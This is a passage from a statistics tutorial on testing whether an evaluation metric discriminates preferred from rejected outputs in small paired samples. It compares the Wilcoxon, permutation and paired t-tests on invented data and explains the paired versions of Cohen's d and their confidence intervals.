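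Splitting the ties' ranks gives the same exact p-value as Pratt's method, because it adds the same constant to both rank sums for every pattern of signs. The p-values differ only under the normal approximation, where SciPy uses a larger standard deviation when it splits the ranks. For the data with four ties, the approximate p-value is 0.129 with splitting and 0.119 with Pratt's method.

By default, SciPy drops ties, while R has used Pratt's method for exact p-values since version 4.6.0 and, according to its manual, will use it for approximate ones from version 4.7.0. With default settings, a Python user would therefore report a significant 0.039 for the third row of the table, and an R user a non-significant 0.070. *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2021), a manual page for the statistics program JMP, also describes an adjustment based on Pratt's method. The analyst should choose how to treat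 ties before seeing the p-values and name the method in the results.

### Symmetry and the median

The Wilcoxon test compares the rank sums of wins and losses, so in general it doesn't test whether the median difference is zero, though many people describe it that way. Suppose a metric wins twelve pairs and loses five, and every loss is larger than every win. The median difference is a win, but the wins' ranks (1 to 12) add up to 78 and the losses' ranks (13 to 17) add up to 75. The sums are almost equal, so the p-value is about 0.96.

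Conversely, if a metric narrowly loses twelve pairs and wins the other twelve by wide margins, it wins only half of its pairs, but the p-value is about 0.04.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, meaning that a win of any given size is as likely as a loss of that size. Both the R and SciPy manuals define it this way, although the SciPy manual's interpretation of the corn example refers to the median. To draw a conclusion about the median, the analyst must also assume that the differences are symmetric about some centre, which need not be zero. Fay notes in *wsrTest function*, the manual page for an R command, that the centre of a symmetric distribution is both its median and its mean. Under the symmetry assumption, the test becomes a test of location, with the null hypothesis that the centre is zero.

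Li and Johnson (2014) trace the confusion to the use of one name for two tests that share a statistic. One tests for symmetry, and the other tests the median of a distribution assumed to be symmetric. They propose giving the tests separate names. Textbooks often omit the symmetry assumption. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that only 14 mentioned symmetry in connection with the test.

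A preference-discrimination experiment can use the test to check whether the differences are symmetric about zero, without assuming anything else about the shape of their distribution. In pair 11, the metric gave one output 70 points and the other 30. If the labels carry no information about the scores, the output with 70 points was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one, so the difference was equally likely to be 40 or −40. The same reasoning applies to every pair. If P is the preferred score and R the rejected score, swapping the labels turns (P, R) into (R, P). If that swap changes none of the probabilities, D = P − R has the same distribution as −D = R − P, so D is symmetric about zero.

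So symmetry follows from the null hypothesis of no discrimination. The exact p-value is valid even if the scores are skewed and some prompts produce much larger differences than others, as long as the pairs are independent.

Urbano argues that researchers should stop using the test, but his argument concerns a different null hypothesis, that two search systems have equal mean scores. Even when the means are equal, the differences can be skewed, and the Wilcoxon test can then reject the null hypothesis far too often. As with the paired t-test, this skew threatens claims about a metric's mean margin, but not the claim that its scores carry some information about the labels.

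*Time for a change* notes that strict use of the Wilcoxon test would require first testing the differences for symmetry, which researchers rarely do. With a dozen pairs, a symmetry test would miss all but the most extreme skew, and it is unnecessary if the null hypothesis is no discrimination.

The test can also miss a clear pattern. In the example with twelve narrow wins and five wide losses, every large difference favours the rejected output, but the number of wins offsets the size of the losses.

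### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the usual estimate of the size of the difference to report with the Wilcoxon test. The analyst averages every possible pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of those averages. Twelve differences give 78 averages. In the invented data, the two middle averages are 4.5 and 5, so the estimate is 4.75 points, compared with a mean difference of 6.83 and a median difference of 5.

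The eleven decided pairs have 66 of these averages, of which 59 are positive and 7 are negative. These counts equal the two rank sums, as they always do when there are no ties or tied ranks. A significant result in the metric's favour therefore means that an unusually large share of the averages is positive.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate changes little when one pair is extreme. If the difference in pair 11 were 400 points instead of 40, the mean would rise to 36.8, but the estimate would still be 4.75. If the difference were 12 points, both would be 4.5.

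Ties also affect the estimate. Leaving out pair 12, which is a tie, raises it from 4.75 to 5.5 points. Dropping a tie from the ranking may not change the p-value, as in the invented data, but a tie is evidence that the metric's typical margin is small, so the analyst should keep it as a difference of zero when computing the estimate.

The same 78 averages also provide a confidence interval. With twelve differences, a losing rank sum of 13 or less is significant at the 0.05 level, so the analyst leaves out the 13 smallest and the 13 largest averages. The rest give an interval from 1 to 10 points, with a confidence level of about 96%. The level isn't exactly 95% because the rank sums can take only certain values. The paired t-test interval ran from −0.5 to 14.1 points, and pair 11 accounted for much of its width.

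Strictly, the Hodges–Lehmann method estimates the pseudomedian, which the R manual defines as the median of the average of two values drawn independently from the same distribution. If the differences are symmetric, the pseudomedian equals the median and the mean, and the confidence interval applies to all three. If they are skewed, the three can differ, and the interval may not contain the true mean margin even when the p-value against no discrimination is valid. The label-swapping argument guarantees symmetry only when the metric does not discriminate, so the differences can have any shape when it does.

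## Choosing between the two tests on a small sample

For the twelve invented pairs, the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.063 and the Wilcoxon test gives 0.019, so only the Wilcoxon result is significant at a cut-off of 0.05. The difference arises partly because pair 11 distorts the mean but not the ranks. This is not the full explanation, because another test of the mean agrees with the Wilcoxon test.

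### A permutation test on the mean

The permutation test uses the differences in points, as the t-test does, but gets its p-value by counting sign patterns, as the Wilcoxon test does. The analyst calculates the mean difference for each of the 2,048 sign patterns and counts the means that are at least as far from zero as the observed 6.83.

The eleven absolute differences add up to 96 points, of which the two losses make up 7. In 19 of the 2,048 possible sign patterns, the losses add up to 7 points or less, so the pattern favours the metric at least as strongly as the observed one. Another 19 are as extreme in the opposite direction, which gives a p-value of 38/2,048, or 0.019. This matches the Wilcoxon p-value exactly because the nine smallest differences happen to equal their ranks. With most data, the two p-values would differ slightly.

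The gap between 0.063 and 0.019 therefore comes from the t-test's approximation, not from its use of the mean. The approximation treats the differences as normally distributed, which would make chance totals form a single bell-shaped cluster around zero. The actual totals form two clusters, centred on 40 and −40, because each pattern either adds or subtracts the 40 points of pair 11. Each cluster has a standard deviation of about 20. A single normal curve with the same overall spread puts too much probability beyond the observed total of 82, and gives a p-value of 0.067.

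The size of a huge win doesn't affect the permutation test either. Turning pair 11 into a loss puts at least 40 points on the losing side, so no pattern with that change comes close to the observed result. Whether any other pattern counts toward the p-value depends only on the other ten pairs. The size of a huge loss does affect the test, as the last row of the table shows.

*Two-sided p-values for the twelve pairs if pair 11 had ended differently*

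| Pair 11 | Paired t-test | Permutation test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 70 | 0.129 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Win by 40 (actual) | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Win by 12 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Loss by 12 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Loss by 40 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

If the metric had lost pair 11 by 40 points, it would still have won eight of the eleven decided pairs, but its mean difference would be only 0.2 points. Both tests of the mean would then show no evidence of discrimination. The Wilcoxon test would give a p-value of 0.21, because the loss has rank 11 however large it is. The choice between the permutation test and the Wilcoxon test therefore depends on whether a very large margin should count in full.

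The permutation test has the same smallest possible p-value as the Wilcoxon test, so it also needs at least six decided pairs to reach 0.05. With thirty or more decided pairs, a computer usually draws a few thousand sign patterns at random instead of listing them all.

### Simulations on evaluation scores

Unlike a single data set, simulations can show which test is better in general, because the researcher decides whether a real difference exists and then counts how often each test finds one.

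In September 2026, Arawjo published simulations of two conditions scored on the same items, which is the structure of a preference experiment. The scores were pass/fail marks, continuous scores from 0 to 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous scores had 14 distribution shapes, including strongly skewed ones and one in which 70% of scores were zero, and the ratings had 13 shapes. He combined each shape with seven levels of measurement noise. He measured false positives by giving both conditions the same distribution, and power by raising one condition's scores by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. He ran each combination 300 times and reports results for samples of 20 to 100 items.

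*False positives and power in Arawjo's simulated data, averaged over all combinations*

| Test | False positives, continuous | Power, continuous | False positives, ratings | Power, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Wilcoxon test | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Permutation test | 4.8% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Sign test | 3.2% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 40.8% |
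| Bootstrap | 6.6% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 51.5% |

The t-test and the Wilcoxon test have almost the same power on continuous scores, and the t-test has 2 percentage points more power on ratings. The difference was larger on real continuous benchmark scores, where the t-test had 72.9% power and the Wilcoxon test had 69.6%. Arawjo measured false positives on the real scores by randomly swapping the two scores of each item, which is the same as assuming that the labels carry no information. The false positive rates were 4.7% for the t-test and 4.6% for the Wilcoxon test.

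These averages are more reliable than the results for any one combination, because with 300 runs, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The worst combination for continuous scores had a rate of 9.7% under both tests, but among hundreds of combinations, chance could explain most of the excess over 5%.

The permutation test loses power on ratings because the differences are whole numbers, so their total can take only a limited number of values. Its exact p-values therefore come in large steps, and the largest one below 0.05 may be 0.03. The t-test's p-values don't have these steps.

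The bootstrap has the highest power, but only because it produces too many false positives. It draws new samples from the observed differences, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means to estimate the uncertainty. In a small sample this estimate is too low, as it is when 1.96 is used in place of the t multiplier, because the observed differences usually vary less around their own mean than around the true one. On continuous scores, the bootstrap's false-positive rate was 7.0% with 20 items and 5.5% with 100. With 15 items, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 91.7% of the time on continuous scores and 62.9% on pass/fail scores. With 100 items, the pass/fail figure was still only 88.6%. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. A smoothed version, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, avoids the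 false positives but has less power than the t-test.

The ordinary t interval did well, covering the true difference 94.9% of the time for continuous scores and 94.7% for ratings. For continuous scores with fixed limits, he prefers a t interval on a transformed scale, which cannot extend past those limits. The gain is small on average, but for ratings the ordinary interval's coverage fell to 74% in the worst combination, while the transformed interval's coverage never fell below 89%.

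Arawjo found no clear winner among the tests but recommends Wilcoxon for continuous scores and ratings. He argues that it is slightly more cautious in small samples, doesn't assume a particular distribution, such as the normal, and is already familiar in many fields. The difference in caution is only 0.1 points on continuous scores and 0.6 on ratings, so it is a weak reason to choose Wilcoxon. Avoiding the assumption of normality matters more, because an experimenter with a dozen pairs cannot check it. His software package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the twelve invented pairs.

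### Why other simulations reached different verdicts

Researchers have compared the two tests for decades, with some favoring the t-test and others the Wilcoxon test. Blair and Higgins (1985), in *Comparison of the Power of the Paired Samples t Test*, simulated ten population shapes. The t-test had slightly more power on normal data and at most a modest advantage on other shapes. The Wilcoxon test had more power more often, sometimes by a very wide margin, and its advantage often grew with sample size.

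Two decades later, Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007), in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They generated 27,850 data sets of ratings on 5-point and 7-point scales, with 5, 10 or 15 ratings each, and tested whether the mean equalled a given value. The Wilcoxon test rejected more often than the t-test in only 18 of 630 comparisons. With ten ratings on the 5-point scale and a true mean one point above the tested value, the t-test found the difference 82.5% of the time and the Wilcoxon test 67.8%. With fifteen ratings, the figures were 95.8% and 93.0%.

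Much of this conflict comes from the tails of the distributions. A very large difference inflates the standard deviation and can prevent the t-test from detecting an effect, as pair 11 does. On a 5-point scale no rating can be far from the rest, and Meek and colleagues drew their ratings from binomial distributions, which have light tails. The t-test then doesn't need the protection that ranks provide. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of distribution might explain their results.

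Large-sample theory shows the same pattern. Meek and colleagues cite the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test, which is 0.955 for normal data and never less than 0.864. The Wilcoxon test therefore needs about 105 pairs to match the power of a t-test on 100 pairs if the differences are normal, and at most 116 for any other shape. If the differences have heavy tails, it can need far fewer than 100, and its relative efficiency has no upper limit. These figures describe small effects in very large samples, so they are only a rough guide for a dozen pairs.

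The comparison on ratings was also uneven because, with ten ratings on the 5-point scale, the t-test had a false-positive rate of 4.1% and the Wilcoxon test only 1.9%. A test that rejects less often when there is no effect will usually also miss more real effects. The Wilcoxon test normally drops ties, which here are ratings equal to the tested value. When the true mean and the tested value are both 3, the binomial distribution makes 37.5% of the ratings ties. That leaves about six of the ten, and with six ratings the Wilcoxon test can reach 0.05 only if all of them fall on the same side of the tested value. Preference pairs scored on a 5-point scale can produce as many ties.

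Urbano's objection to the Wilcoxon test applies when testing for a mean margin, not when testing for discrimination. He simulated skewed differences with a true mean of zero. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis 11.7% of the time with 50 values and 62.9% with 500, while the t-test rejected it 5.6% and 5.2% of the time. Arawjo did not find this problem because his two conditions had the same distribution when there was no effect, so their differences were symmetric.

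Researchers who agree on the error rates can still recommend different tests. Urbano describes two groups that simulated search-engine scores. His own group compares power only among tests that keep false positives at the nominal rate. The other group accepts a slightly higher false-positive rate in exchange for more power and recommends the Wilcoxon test.

### Five pairs or fewer

With five decided pairs, the t-test can reach two-sided significance at 0.05, but the Wilcoxon and permutation tests cannot. *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) examined whether the t-test can be trusted with samples of two, three and five, using 100,000 repetitions per setting. Its one-sample results apply directly to paired data, because a paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences.

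With normal data, the false-positive rate was 4.9% or 5.0% at every sample size, but power was low unless the effect was large. With five differences, the test detected a true mean of one standard deviation 40% of the time and a mean of two standard deviations 91% of the time. With three differences, power passed 80% only when the mean was about four standard deviations. De Winter concluded that there is no objection in principle to a t-test on as few as two values. He also found a paired t-test on three pairs feasible if the scores within each pair are highly correlated, since that makes the differences less variable.

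That conclusion depends on the shape of the data. When he drew three values from a strongly skewed distribution with a mean of zero, the false-positive rate was 15.3%, and with fifteen values it was still 13.9%. But when he compared two groups of three from the same distribution, the rate was only 3.4%, because the difference between the two group means is symmetric. A metric with no discrimination also produces symmetric differences, so the high rates matter mainly for claims about the mean margin.

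Suppose a metric wins five pairs by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points. The p-value is 0.0001 from the t-test and 0.0625 from the permutation test. Five wins in a row are no stronger evidence than five heads in a row from a coin. The t-test's p-value is much smaller because the test assumes that the differences are normal, in which case five such similar values would imply a small spread in the population. Five values can't confirm that assumption. An experimenter with so few pairs should report the differences themselves and not rest a claim on the p-value.

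### Letting a normality test choose

Many researchers choose between the two tests by first running the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the values come from a normal distribution. If its p-value is above 0.05, they use the t-test, and otherwise the Wilcoxon test. Students learn this early; Zygmont (2023), in *Managing the Assumption of Normality within the General Linear Model*, cites a review of 61 textbooks in which 76% of the undergraduate ones discussed switching to ranks when data are not normal.

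Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, followed this procedure in a study of 14 physicians. Each physician used and rated two interfaces for querying health records, one that answers a single question and one that holds a conversation. Based on the Shapiro–Wilk results, the researchers chose the Wilcoxon test for three of the seven measures and the t-test for the other four. Two of those choices were very close, with normality p-values of 0.045 for expected performance and 0.052 for anxiety. The paper reports both tests for every measure, and they agreed on significance for all seven. For anxiety, the p-value was 0.196 with the t-test and 0.201 with the Wilcoxon test.

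In *SciCom Wiki* (2025), which evaluates a digital library for science videos and podcasts, the same procedure led to different tests for different tasks. The paper used the Wilcoxon test for three tasks, with normality p-values of 0.032, 0.042 and 0.046, and the t-test for another, with a p-value of 0.13. With samples this small, changing one observation could easily change which test is used.

One argument for the procedure is that it is a fixed rule, so the analyst can write it down in advance and cannot pick the more flattering result. It also catches gross outliers. For the twelve invented pairs, the Shapiro–Wilk p-value is about 0.002, which correctly points away from the t-test. *Against normality testing* (2023) concedes that the procedure might have better error rates than choosing a test blindly. Its simulation, on two independent groups, gave mixed results. With normal data, the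 two-step procedure was no better than always using the t-test. With evenly spread data, it often switched to ranks when the t-test was the better choice.

The main objection is that normality tests have little power in small samples. If pair 11 had been a win by 25 points, more than twice the next largest difference, the Shapiro–Wilk p-value would be about 0.19 and the procedure would choose the t-test. Zygmont calls this lack of power a paradox, since non-normal data harm the t-test most in small samples. In large samples, the normality test detects departures too small to matter.

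Choosing a test after looking at the data also changes that test's error rate. In the earlier example, a metric has many narrow wins, rare large losses and a true mean difference of zero. Many samples with no large loss look normal, so the researcher runs a t-test and gets a highly significant but false result. In this example, the t-test is most misleading on the samples that pass the normality check. Zygmont notes that published studies disagree on how much this two-step procedure raises false positives, because the result depends on which tests they combine. After simulating 18 normality tests on 18 non-normal distributions, he advises against using any of these tests to choose the main test.

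Switching between the tests also gains little. In Arawjo's simulations, always using the Wilcoxon test reduced power by between half a percentage point and about three percentage points. A normality test is often wrong with a dozen pairs, so using one to choose between the tests is unlikely to recover much of that loss.

Zygmont prefers an older suggestion by the statisticians Robert Hogg and John Tukey to run both kinds of test every time. If they agree, as in the physician study, the choice doesn't matter. If they disagree, the analyst looks for the reason, which in the invented data is pair 11. Running both tests works as a check, but reporting only the smaller p-value can raise the false-positive rate. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one of them falsely rejects is between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they reject the same samples.

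### One-sided tests

All the p-values so far are two-sided. A one-sided test counts only results in the direction the experimenter predicted, here that the preferred output scores higher. When the result goes in that direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one for the tests used here.

*P-values for the twelve invented pairs*

| Test | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.063 | 0.032 |
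| Permutation test | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Wilcoxon test | 0.019 | 0.009 |

A one-sided t-test would make the result significant. Five wins out of five would also be significant under one-sided exact tests, with a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031.

A one-sided test in a preference experiment can't detect a metric that reliably scores the worse outputs higher. If the signs of all twelve differences were reversed, for example, the one-sided t-test would give a p-value of 0.968. There is still a reasonable case for the test, because the experimenter has a clear prediction and wouldn't adopt such a metric. But the metric's scores would carry information about the labels, and the likely cause is a fault worth finding, such as swapped columns or a scale on which low scores are good.

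The experimenter has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing any scores. Someone who chooses it after seeing which way the mean points, then tests at 0.05, has a false-positive rate of 10%, because a difference in either direction can now count as significant. Readers can't tell from the p-value when the direction was chosen. A two-sided test avoids this doubt, so it is the better default. An experimenter who plans a one-sided test can use a cut-off of 0.025, which makes significance in the predicted direction as hard to reach as in a two-sided test at 0.05.

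### Fixing the test in advance

Before scoring the outputs, the experimenter should write down the main test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, how it will treat ties and the p-value cut-off. In the invented data, changing only the test lowers the p-value from 0.063 to 0.019, and making it one-sided lowers it further to 0.009. An analyst who can make these choices after seeing the scores will often get a p-value below 0.05 even for a useless metric.

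The right test depends on the kind of score and on what the experimenter wants to know.

*Suggested main test*

| Scores | Does the metric discriminate at all? | Is its mean margin different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine scale, such as 0 to 100 | Exact Wilcoxon test, or the permutation test if large margins should count in full | Paired t-test with its interval |
| Ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon test | Paired t-test with its interval |
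| Pass or fail | McNemar's test, mid-p version | The same test |

On a fine scale, one faulty or unusual output can produce a difference many times larger than the others, so the Wilcoxon test's protection against outliers is worth a small loss of power. On a short rating scale, outliers can't be extreme and ties are common, which slightly favours the t-test. An experimenter who uses the Wilcoxon test as the main test on a short scale should collect extra pairs to make up for those lost to ties.

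With pass/fail scores, every difference is 1, 0 or −1. The mean difference is then zero only when wins and losses are equally likely, so the two questions in the table are the same. A sign test on such scores is called McNemar's test. Its mid-p version counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes the test less strict. In Arawjo's simulations, this raised power from 28.4% to 33.2% and false positives from 1.0% to 1.9%, still well below 5%. The Wilcoxon test had slightly more power, but it disagreed with the confidence interval he recommends about three times as often.

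When a dozen differences might come from a skewed distribution, neither test can safely support a claim about the mean margin. De Winter reports a false-positive rate of 13.9% with fifteen values, and Urbano's results show that switching to the Wilcoxon test does not solve the problem. The experimenter needs to collect more pairs or limit the claim to whether the metric discriminates.

The invented experiment tests whether the metric discriminates, and the metric's 0-to-100 scale is wide enough for outliers. According to the table, the appropriate test is therefore an exact, two-sided Wilcoxon test, which gives a p-value of 0.019. An experimenter who had specified the t-test beforehand would have to report its p-value of 0.063 as the main result, and could add the Wilcoxon p-value as an unplanned check.

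## Cohen's d for paired scores

Cohen's d is a standardised effect size, calculated by dividing the mean difference by a standard deviation. With paired scores, there is more than one standard deviation to divide by, and researchers often call the result "Cohen's d" whichever one they use. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a subscript to show which version a paper reports.

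### Three versions

The simplest version for pairs is d_z, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The z stands for the difference between two scores, X and Y. Another version, d_av, is the mean difference divided by the average of the two sets' standard deviations, which are 8.46 for the preferred scores and 12.80 for the rejected ones.

The third version, d_rm (for "repeated measures"), starts from d_z and adjusts it for r, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

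d_rm = d_z × √(2(1 − r))

*Three versions of Cohen's d for the twelve invented pairs*

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d_z | 6.83 / 11.46 | 0.60 |
| d_av | 6.83 / 10.63 | 0.64 |
| d_rm | 0.596 × √(2 × (1 − 0.48)) | 0.61 |

*Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, also uses the name d_av, but it averages the two variances and then takes the square root, which gives 0.63. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of only one set, which gives 0.81 with the preferred scores and 0.53 with the rejected ones. A paper could therefore report a Cohen's d anywhere from 0.53 to 0.81 for these twelve pairs.

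### Why the correlation matters

The three main versions nearly agree here because the correlation is 0.48. With other correlations, d_z can be very different from d_av. Suppose both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, s. The variance of the differences is then

Var(D) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

so the standard deviation of the differences is s√(2(1 − r)). Since d_av is the mean difference divided by s,

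d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

If r is 0.5, the square root is 1, so d_z and d_av are equal. A higher correlation makes the differences less variable, which raises d_z but leaves d_av unchanged.

*Ratio of d_z to d_av when the standard deviations are equal*

| Correlation | d_z divided by d_av |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 7.07 |

The formula is approximate when the standard deviations differ. For the invented data, it predicts a d_z 2% below d_av, but the actual gap is 7%.

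*Mean Differences* compares two data sets that have the same means and standard deviations but different correlations. With a correlation of 0.95, d_z is 1.24, and with a correlation of 0.05 it is 0.31. In both cases d_av is 0.43.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an example with ten people who recognised words after a related or an unrelated word. They were 17 milliseconds faster on average after a related word. The standard deviations of their reaction times in the two conditions were 52.2 and 57.2 milliseconds, but the standard deviation of the differences was only 17.7, because people who were slow in one condition tended to be slow in the other. So d_z is 0.96 and d_av is 0.31.

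A reader who sees "Cohen's d = 0.9" with no formula can't tell how far apart the scores are. If the number is d_z and the correlation between the paired scores is 0.9, d_av is about 0.4. Another paper's d_av of 0.6 would look smaller than the reported 0.9, although it describes a wider gap relative to the spread of the scores. Preference experiments are especially prone to this problem because the correlation depends on how the experimenter obtained the rejected outputs.

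### Arguments for each version

The objection to d_z is that it depends on the correlation between the paired scores, which has nothing to do with the size of an effect. Lakens attributes this view to Dunlap and colleagues, who argued in 1996 that a high correlation only makes an effect easier to detect, by reducing the standard error. On that view, d_z overestimates the effect whenever the correlation is above 0.5. A study with two independent groups has no such correlation, so its d is comparable with d_av but not with d_z.

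Comparability matters most in a meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies. According to Morris and DeShon (2002), an analyst combining paired and independent-groups studies must convert all the effect sizes to a common metric, check that the studies estimate the same effect, and calculate each study's sampling variance with a formula that suits its design. Converting between d_z and d_av requires the correlation between the paired scores, which many papers leave out.

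Lakens accepts d_av for such comparisons but rejects what he calls "designism", the assumption that independent groups are the natural standard. His counterexample is that people slow down after making an error in a reaction-time task. This change happens within one person from one moment to the next, so it can't be studied by comparing separate groups. He argues that the difference is the natural thing to measure in this case, and that d_z describes it accurately.

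For a preference experiment, the choice between d_z and d_av depends on how the metric will be used. If a developer uses it to choose between two answers to the same prompt, d_z is more suitable because only the difference within each pair matters. A metric that scores every answer to a hard prompt 30 points lower can still choose well. If the developer instead keeps every answer that scores above 60, d_av is more informative because it reflects variation between prompts, which can put good answers to hard prompts below the cut-off even when d_z is high.

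The case for d_rm is weaker because it can be far too small when the two standard deviations differ. When they are equal, it equals d_av. If the invented scores kept their means and standard deviations but had a correlation of 0.99, d_av would still be 0.64, while d_rm would be only 0.21. Wolff Smith and Beretvas (2009), in *Estimation of the Standardized Mean Difference for Repeated Measures Designs*, found in simulations that the usual d_rm became more biased as the two variances became more unequal. A version they modified for unequal variances did consistently better.

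Lakens generally recommends reporting d_av or d_rm, partly because readers can calculate d_z themselves. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of how strongly people associate words with colours, reports both d_z and d_av where it can, because the two measures use different standard deviations. Readers can calculate all three versions if a paper reports the mean difference, the two standard deviations and the correlation.

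### Getting d_z from a published t

The paired t statistic is the mean difference divided by SD(D)/√n, so

t = d_z × √n

and d_z is t divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For example, from "t(11) = 2.06" a reader can tell that there were twelve pairs, one more than the degrees of freedom. Dividing 2.06 by √12 gives 0.59, which differs from 0.60 only because 2.06 is a rounded value.

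*Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research*, a review of experiments that tested each person under two conditions, used this formula for all its effect sizes. It chose d_z because d_z uses the same information as the paired t-test, so its confidence intervals fit the published p-values better, and because it doesn't require the correlation, which papers rarely report. When a study gave only an F statistic from a two-condition analysis of variance, the review took its square root to get t. When a study gave only an exact p-value and the sample size, the review looked up the corresponding t. Neither F nor a two-sided p-value shows the direction of the difference, so the reader has to get the sign from the means.

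A p-value can be converted to d_z only if it comes from a t-test. The Wilcoxon p-value for the invented data is 0.019, and treating it as a t-test result would give a d_z of about 0.80 instead of 0.60.

### Correcting for small samples

In small samples, d is too large on average. Its denominator is an estimated standard deviation, and an underestimate raises d more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. For example, if the mean difference is 6 and the true standard deviation is 10, the correct value is 0.60. An estimate of 8 gives 0.75 and an estimate of 12 gives 0.50, which average 0.625.

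The usual correction is to multiply d by

1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)

where df is the degrees of freedom. With 11 degrees of freedom the factor is 0.930, so d_z falls from 0.60 to 0.55. With five pairs the factor is 0.80, and with thirty it is 0.97. Statisticians call the corrected value Hedges' g. There is also an exact factor, which metafor's *Morris (2008)*, a page for users of an R package, writes with the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. For twelve pairs it is also 0.930.

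The correction is less straightforward for d_av. In Lakens's invented example, ten people rate two films on a 10-point scale. The films' mean ratings are 8.7 and 7.7, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.95 and a correlation of 0.73, so d_z is 1.50 and d_av is 1.13. Lakens corrects d_av to 1.08 using the factor for 18 degrees of freedom, as if twenty different people had each rated one film. The factor for a paired test, which has 9 degrees of freedom, would give 1.03. Neither factor is exact for correlated scores, and Lakens notes that the correction does not completely remove the bias from d_av.

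### Confidence intervals for d

The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in d itself. *Mean Differences* gives an approximate standard error for d_z:

√(1/n + d_z²/(2n))

For the invented data, the standard error is 0.313. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.21, so the twelve pairs are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate.

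This approximation assumes a large sample, so with few pairs it can contradict the t-test. For example, if six pairs give a t of 2.45, d_z is 1.00 and its standard error is 0.50. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98, which excludes zero. But the t-test's p-value is 0.058, so the interval should include zero.

A better method uses the noncentral t-distribution, which describes how t varies when the true mean difference is not zero. Its position depends on the true d_z multiplied by √n. It is skewed because underestimating the standard deviation moves t further away from zero than overestimating it moves t toward zero.

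The upper limit is the true d_z at which a t as low as the observed 2.06 would occur only 2.5% of the time. For twelve pairs, this is 1.20. The lower limit is the true d_z at which a t as high as 2.06 would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is −0.03. Statistical software searches for both values. The interval excludes zero exactly when the t-test is significant at 0.05, because both use the same distribution.

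The two intervals are almost the same here. Both assume normally distributed differences, but the differences are clearly not normal when pair 11 is included, so the second decimal place means little.

The confidence interval should be for the same version of d as the estimate. For the film ratings, Lakens reports a d_z of 1.50 with an interval from 0.42 to 1.80. The noncentral t-distribution gives 0.56 to 2.40 for d_z. Rescaling those limits to d_av gives 0.42 to 1.80, so the reported interval is evidently for d_av. Since this error appears in a guide to the versions of d, it probably appears in other papers too.

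### Small, medium and large

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen proposed these labels for researchers planning a study who had no better way to guess the size of the effect. He chose values that matched his impression of the effects behavioural scientists usually found, and he warned that they were arbitrary. Cohen (1992) kept the same three levels in a short guide that he limited to the simplest cases.

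Lakens advises using the labels only when a finding is so new that there is nothing to compare it with. He adds that a small effect can matter a great deal, such as a treatment that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1.

Cohen's labels fit d_z on model scores badly. He defined them for differences between two independent groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At a correlation of 0.9, a "small" d_av of 0.2 corresponds to a d_z of 0.45, and at 0.97 it corresponds to 0.82, which is "large". The reaction-time example is also small by d_av and large by d_z.

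The experimenter also controls how bad the rejected outputs are. A metric that has a d_z of 2 when the rejected answers are gibberish may have a d_z of 0.3 when each contains one wrong dose. Cohen's values came from studies of people and don't indicate how hard a set of preference pairs is.

Finally, d_z depends on how often the experimenter runs a noisy judge. *Cohen's d_z makes me dizzy when considering measurement error* (2023) works this out for experiments in which each person completes several trials, and a language-model judge that scores each output several times fits the same model. Averaging over K runs divides the variance of the judge's noise by K. Let v be the noise variance of one run as a fraction of the variance of the noise-free scores, and let r be the correlation between the noise-free scores. Then

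observed d_z = noise-free d_z × √((1 − r) / (1 − r + v/K))

observed d_av = noise-free d_av × √(1 / (1 + v/K))

Suppose r is 0.9, v is 0.25 and the noise-free d_av is 0.30.

*Effect of averaging a judge's scores*

| Runs per output | d_z | d_av |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| No noise | 0.67 | 0.30 |

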